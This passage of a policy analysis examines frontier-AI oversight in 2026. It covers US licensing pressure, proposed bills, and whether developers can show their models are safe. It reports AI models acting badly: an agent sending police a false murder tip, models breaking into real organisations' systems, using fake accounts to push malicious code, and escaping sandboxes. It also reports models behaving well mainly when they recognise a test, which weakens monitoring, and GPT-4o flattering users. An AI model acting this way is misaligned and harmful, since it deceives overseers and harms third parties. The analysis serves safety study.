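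Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law, because every developer has now seen what may happen if it does not cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank usually friendlier to the administration's aims, had reached the same conclusion in June in its commentary *What Should Be Done* (2026). In a CNBC report reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases, but the report also says that officials had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models.

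Three models in one month alone would be weak evidence of a permanent system, but the pressure continued in October, when the White House ordered developers to disclose every known incident in which an AI agent had acted against their intentions. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, called this the closest the administration had come to a mandate.

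Outsiders do not know what a developer has to show. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models it covers among the unknowns. Keeping the standard secret may stop attackers from learning what officials fear most, but it also prevents anyone else from checking whether officials treat developers alike or whether the test could find the danger it is meant to find. The order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon could still pass.

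The administration's public agreement with developers is much gentler. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed what Trump called a "morally binding" accord. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The one-page text asks each company for four levels of checks, including outside assessments and supervision by an independent board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

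The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies then agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments requires a company to delay a release until the auditors report their findings, so inconclusive evidence still favours the developer.

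### What Congress might do

In mid-September, Senate negotiators were debating a bill with a "duty of care" that would require AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the commerce secretary ask them for proof (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). This standard applies to the developer's conduct, so a developer could meet it and still have an unsafe model. The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end of September, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

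In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was offering to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes how it would work. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department and possibly paid by the developer, would periodically examine the company and its models. An evaluator who found a risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to report it. To stop the release, the department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, roughly the same thresholds as in SB 53. No other agency could suspend a model.

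Anthropic's draft leaves the burden of persuasion with the government. The compulsory evaluations would make this burden lighter than the one that defeated the American ban on asbestos, because officials would not have to gather all the evidence themselves. A judge would also be a check on sudden orders like the one Anthropic faced in June. But if the evaluators could not tell whether a model was dangerous, the department would probably lose and the model would be released.

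Three stronger bills were before Congress by early December. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing.

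The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Regulators could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. The draft is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

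| Regime | Who supplies the evidence? | How strong must it be? | Who judges it? | If it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | The developer | The developer decides | The developer | Release |
| EU AI Act with its code | The developer | Each risk acceptable by the developer's own test | The developer, then the Commission | A signatory should wait, but the Commission must act to remove a model |
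| Federal testing | The developer gives access, officials test | Unpublished | Officials | Unknown, though officials have asked for delay |
| White House accord | The developer and its auditor | No common standard | The developer and its board | Release |
| Duty of care (Senate talks) | The developer, on request | Reasonable steps | The commerce secretary | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators, then the Commerce Department | Danger above set thresholds | A federal judge | Probably release |
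| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Independent testers | No binding federal standard | A new regulator | Probably release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | Federal standards | The commerce secretary | Depends on the standards |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Independent testers | Enough for approval | A new regulator | No release |

Since 1962, American drug law has had a published standard, an outside body that decides whether a drug meets it, and a rule that keeps the drug off the market if the evidence falls short. No regime now in force for frontier AI has all three.

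Rules that apply only at release also do not cover what a model does before then. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn reports that the company did not tell the governments involved until months afterwards. SB 53 requires developers to summarise such risks for the state, while the SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally.

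### Ban it, approve it, or pay for the harm

The strictest position concerns AI that does not exist yet. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it. Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed a ban with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

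The best argument for this position is that a mistake might leave nobody to correct it. A ban on development also guards against harm that a system might do before release, and requiring consensus stops a developer from being the sole judge of whether its own system is safe. But the statement does not specify how much agreement counts as consensus. If a few determined dissenters could block consensus, no evidence would meet the standard. The Supreme Court saw the same problem in demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt from psychiatrists. Someone would also have to decide when an ordinary frontier model was about to become superintelligent, and developers might find out only by training it.

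Other groups want binding tests for the models that companies are building now. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate to let the government set safety standards and to require independent evaluation before both internal and public use. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary disclosure lets companies decide what to reveal. This is a good reason to stop letting developers choose the evidence, but it does not show that the government already knows which tests to require. A poor compulsory test could falsely reassure everyone at once.

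Supporters of strict liability would let the developer decide whether to release a model and make it pay for any harm, even if it had been careful. Kahn compares this with the law on dangerous animals, which in many places makes a tiger's owner responsible for anyone the tiger hurts. The rule appeals to supporters because nobody has to agree in advance on how safe is safe enough. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm has a reason to look for faults and to delay release when it is unsure. An injured person would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent.

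Liability fails for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Kahn also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI, presumably because developers cannot control what others do with a model they download. But liability can work alongside testing, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

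Opponents of approval before release worry about delay and about who would hold the power to approve models. A month's delay can matter to a developer whose rivals are close behind, and to network defenders who need the newest model to find flaws before attackers do. The order's arrangements for trusted partners partly address the defenders' concern by giving some of them early access. The harm to developers depends on whether foreign rivals would use the month to catch up, and a short review would matter little for a model with a long lead.

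The worry about power is harder to answer, because an official who can hold back any model can use that power to reward friends or punish critics. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly grants one political party early access before an election and denies it to the other. It still wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and review by the courts. Its argument counts against secret approval much more than against approval under published rules.

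An American approval law might also conflict with the Constitution. Courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it is published. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) look for legal ways to constrain dangerous AI, but they class restrictions on releasing open models, or on access to models over the internet, as a prior restraint. They also think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A prior restraint can be lawful, but the government has to justify it, so a law that made developers prove their models safe could leave the government with a heavy burden in court.

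## Can an AI developer show that a frontier model is safe?

In late 2026, a developer can make a reasonable case that its newest model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the case rests mostly on the model not yet being capable of causing one. Evidence about how a model with that capability would behave is much weaker, partly because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

### What developers offer as evidence

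Developers mainly offer four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can make unlikely | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | That the model can do the tasks on the list | Abilities the testers failed to draw out, and anything harder than the hardest task |
| Tests of behaviour | That the model often misbehaves in similar situations | Rare triggers, and misbehaviour that stops when the model recognises a test |
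| Records from use | Frequent harm that people notice | Rare, slow or hidden harm, and faults in the next version |
| Outside review | Mistakes in the developer's reasoning | Facts that the developer withholds or does not know |

A capability test is reassuring only if the model fails it, and testers are running out of tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and METR could not set an upper limit on its capabilities from these tasks alone. METR still judged, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic's own best task-based tests have also saturated, according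 to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so they can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one.

Behaviour is harder to measure than capability. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on tests of behaviour, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

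Records of a model's use can fill part of this gap. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

However, a lack of known incidents is only good evidence of safety if the search for them was thorough. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a batch of transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth incident in that batch while collecting records for METR. It involved an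 early version of Opus 4.6 and had happened in January, but nobody knew about it when METR reviewed that model in March. Because the incident took place in a test, it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use, but it was serious and had gone unnoticed for seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

Outside reviewers depend on what a developer lets them see and publish. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Even reviewers with generous access may be unable to publish the evidence they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company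 shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers cannot check how it reached them.

### A right answer with the burden unmet

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a public safety case for a frontier model. One part addresses misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that the company's models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in some situations. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

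Anthropic bases its claim that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained its current models, and tests of their behaviour. It describes each of these as showing only that severe misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how independent the four kinds of evidence are. Suppose the chance of severe misalignment is 20% at first, and two pieces of evidence are each four times as likely if the model is sound. The chance falls to about 1.5% if the two are independent, but only to about 6% if the second repeats the first. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones could easily share a weakness, since much of that experience also comes from tests.

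In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher. Examples omitted from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

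These findings are consistent, because a conclusion can be right even when the evidence offered for it is poor. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerously misaligned, and that a developer's report would conclude "low risk" for every safe model and for 80% of the dangerous ones. Its conclusion would be correct about 92% of the time. But calling every model safe without reading the report would be correct 90% of the time, so the report adds very little. A developer with the burden of proof has to supply evidence that would probably have looked different if the model were dangerous.

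Whether a developer can show that a model is safe also depends on the standard of proof. A best guess that the risk is low might satisfy a court that asks only what is more likely than not, but it would not satisfy a regulator that wanted the chance of catastrophe to be below 0.1%.

METR describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

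A model's limited capabilities protect people even if the developer is wrong about its aims, but this protection shrinks as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk from much weaker models was low, partly because their capabilities were limited. If the next model can do the dangerous tasks, the developer will have to rely on the evidence about behaviour that METR found inadequate.

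### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will still pass behavioural tests. Anthropic therefore examined Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, for awareness of being tested. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity during automated audits, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

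These percentages do not measure how much better the model behaved because it was being tested. The test might have influenced only a trivial choice, and a model that scores transcripts can misread them. According to the same post, Anthropic barely estimated the size or even the direction of the effect. Researchers could estimate it by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and rerunning the same audits.

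AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of test cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This is higher than Anthropic's 43%, but the two figures measure different things, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. Such awareness could still greatly weaken the evidence from tests that find no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, 1,000 test runs without misbehaviour would normally put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3%. If the model considered that it might be in a test in 960 of them, and those runs revealed nothing about its behaviour elsewhere, only 40 informative runs would remain and the bound would be about 7%. Assuming that the 960 runs reveal nothing is too pessimistic, since some models probably behave the same way in and out of tests, but nobody knows how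 much those runs do reveal.

One of Anthropic's most encouraging results comes from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)). Better training could explain the whole improvement, or Mythos 5.2 might have been better at recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed about this in October, when they compared Mythos 5 with newer models (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)).

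A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation.

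This does not clearly excuse the model, because it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, because otherwise testers could dismiss every bad result as unrealistic while accepting the good ones.

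If tests before release are unreliable, developers can still try to catch misbehaviour in use. They often have one AI model monitor another's actions and written reasoning, and stop it before it does harm. However, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitoring may therefore be getting less reliable at the same time as the tests.

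### Claude Opus 4 and a danger nobody had shown

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it could help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In one trial, described in the model's system card, people wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed its danger threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied stricter safeguards, including filters against requests for help with weapons and better protection against theft of the model.

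The burden of proof was on whoever wanted to use weaker safeguards, and inconclusive evidence counted against them. The precaution also caused fairly little disruption, because most customers could use the model as before. But a precaution only helps if it works, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological dangers, which it had not noticed at the time.

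Anthropic seems to have been less strict about a later threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. By the reasoning of 2025, a developer that cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold should act as if it has. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing METR's estimate that AI was making the company's research about 1.9 times as fast.

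The comparison is imperfect because the two thresholds concern different dangers and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Anthropic had also updated the research threshold before the August report. Such an update may be an improvement, but it is hard to hold a developer to a limit when the developer can change it.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) what had gone wrong.

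Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its scores looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like it, and none of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Like Roger Boisjoly, who could not quantify his worry about cold O-rings, the testers had no numbers to support their concern, while the people who favoured release did. Those numbers were accurate, but users may well prefer a flattering answer, so their approval was weak evidence that the update was good for them.

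OpenAI promised to block future releases over concerns about behaviour, even if the concerns could not be measured precisely and the trial results looked good. This resembles Vaughan's proposal that an engineer's hunch should be enough to stop a launch, and has the same drawback that it can delay something harmless. One case in which the testers were right cannot show how often such doubts would hold back a harmless update.

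### Six weeks before the next model

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones.

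This is a rare case of a developer raising its own standard before an accident, but it may have only a tiny effect on the overall pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China.

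The estimate measures only the delay in dangerous capabilities, which was part of the pause's purpose but not all of it. Six weeks could be valuable if Anthropic uses them to prevent the theft of its models, even if those capabilities arrive almost as soon. A comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work. The decision will be easier to judge once training starts, if Anthropic publishes what it required and how it met the requirement. If Anthropic resumes training only because January has come, the pause will not have changed the burden of proof.

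### How far the comparison with Challenger goes

AI developers also continue their work despite repeatedly finding behaviour they did not intend. *Fortune* reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. But according to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

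Another similarity is the habit of measuring each anomaly against the last one. Mowshowitz describes the alignment risk assessment for Mythos 5.2 as an update to the previous assessment, and calls judgments about whether a model has crossed a threshold "a function of vibes", although he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. Comparing a model with its predecessor is efficient and would reveal a sudden change, but it can also let the accepted risk grow in small steps, as it did when Lawrence Mulloy asked whether the latest O-ring damage was within past experience.

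The shuttle's engineers had a physical explanation of how the joint might fail. Nobody can yet examine a frontier model and calculate which request will make it misbehave, so a critic can seldom make a prediction as specific as Boisjoly's. Allan McDonald's simpler objection, that nobody had shown the motor to work at 26 °F, applies more readily to AI. A critic can likewise object that nobody has shown a new model to be safe when it is more capable than any model its developer has experience with. Unlike an O-ring, a model may also behave differently when engineers are watching it.

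Developers change models much faster than NASA changed the shuttle. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months, which left little time for each version to build up a track record. Fast updates also let developers fix faults quickly. OpenAI could withdraw a bad version of GPT-4o within days, whereas NASA could not call Challenger back after ignition. But withdrawing a model does not undo harm it has already caused, and if someone has stolen the model or the developer has published it for download, others can keep running the faulty version.

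A frontier model is also used on a much larger scale than the shuttle. NASA launched one shuttle at a time and had 24 successful flights to learn from before the accident. If people use a model 100 million times a day and a fault appears once in a million uses, it will appear about 100 times on the first day. That gives the developer far more evidence than NASA had, but the failures occur before anyone has had time to respond. Releasing the model in stages would reduce their number, but it would do little against a danger that only a few malicious users would look for, or that appears only when many copies of the model work together.

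Finally, an AI failure can be harder to notice than the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the only evidence may be a few lines in one of several hundred million transcripts, so a series of releases can appear safe even if some were not.
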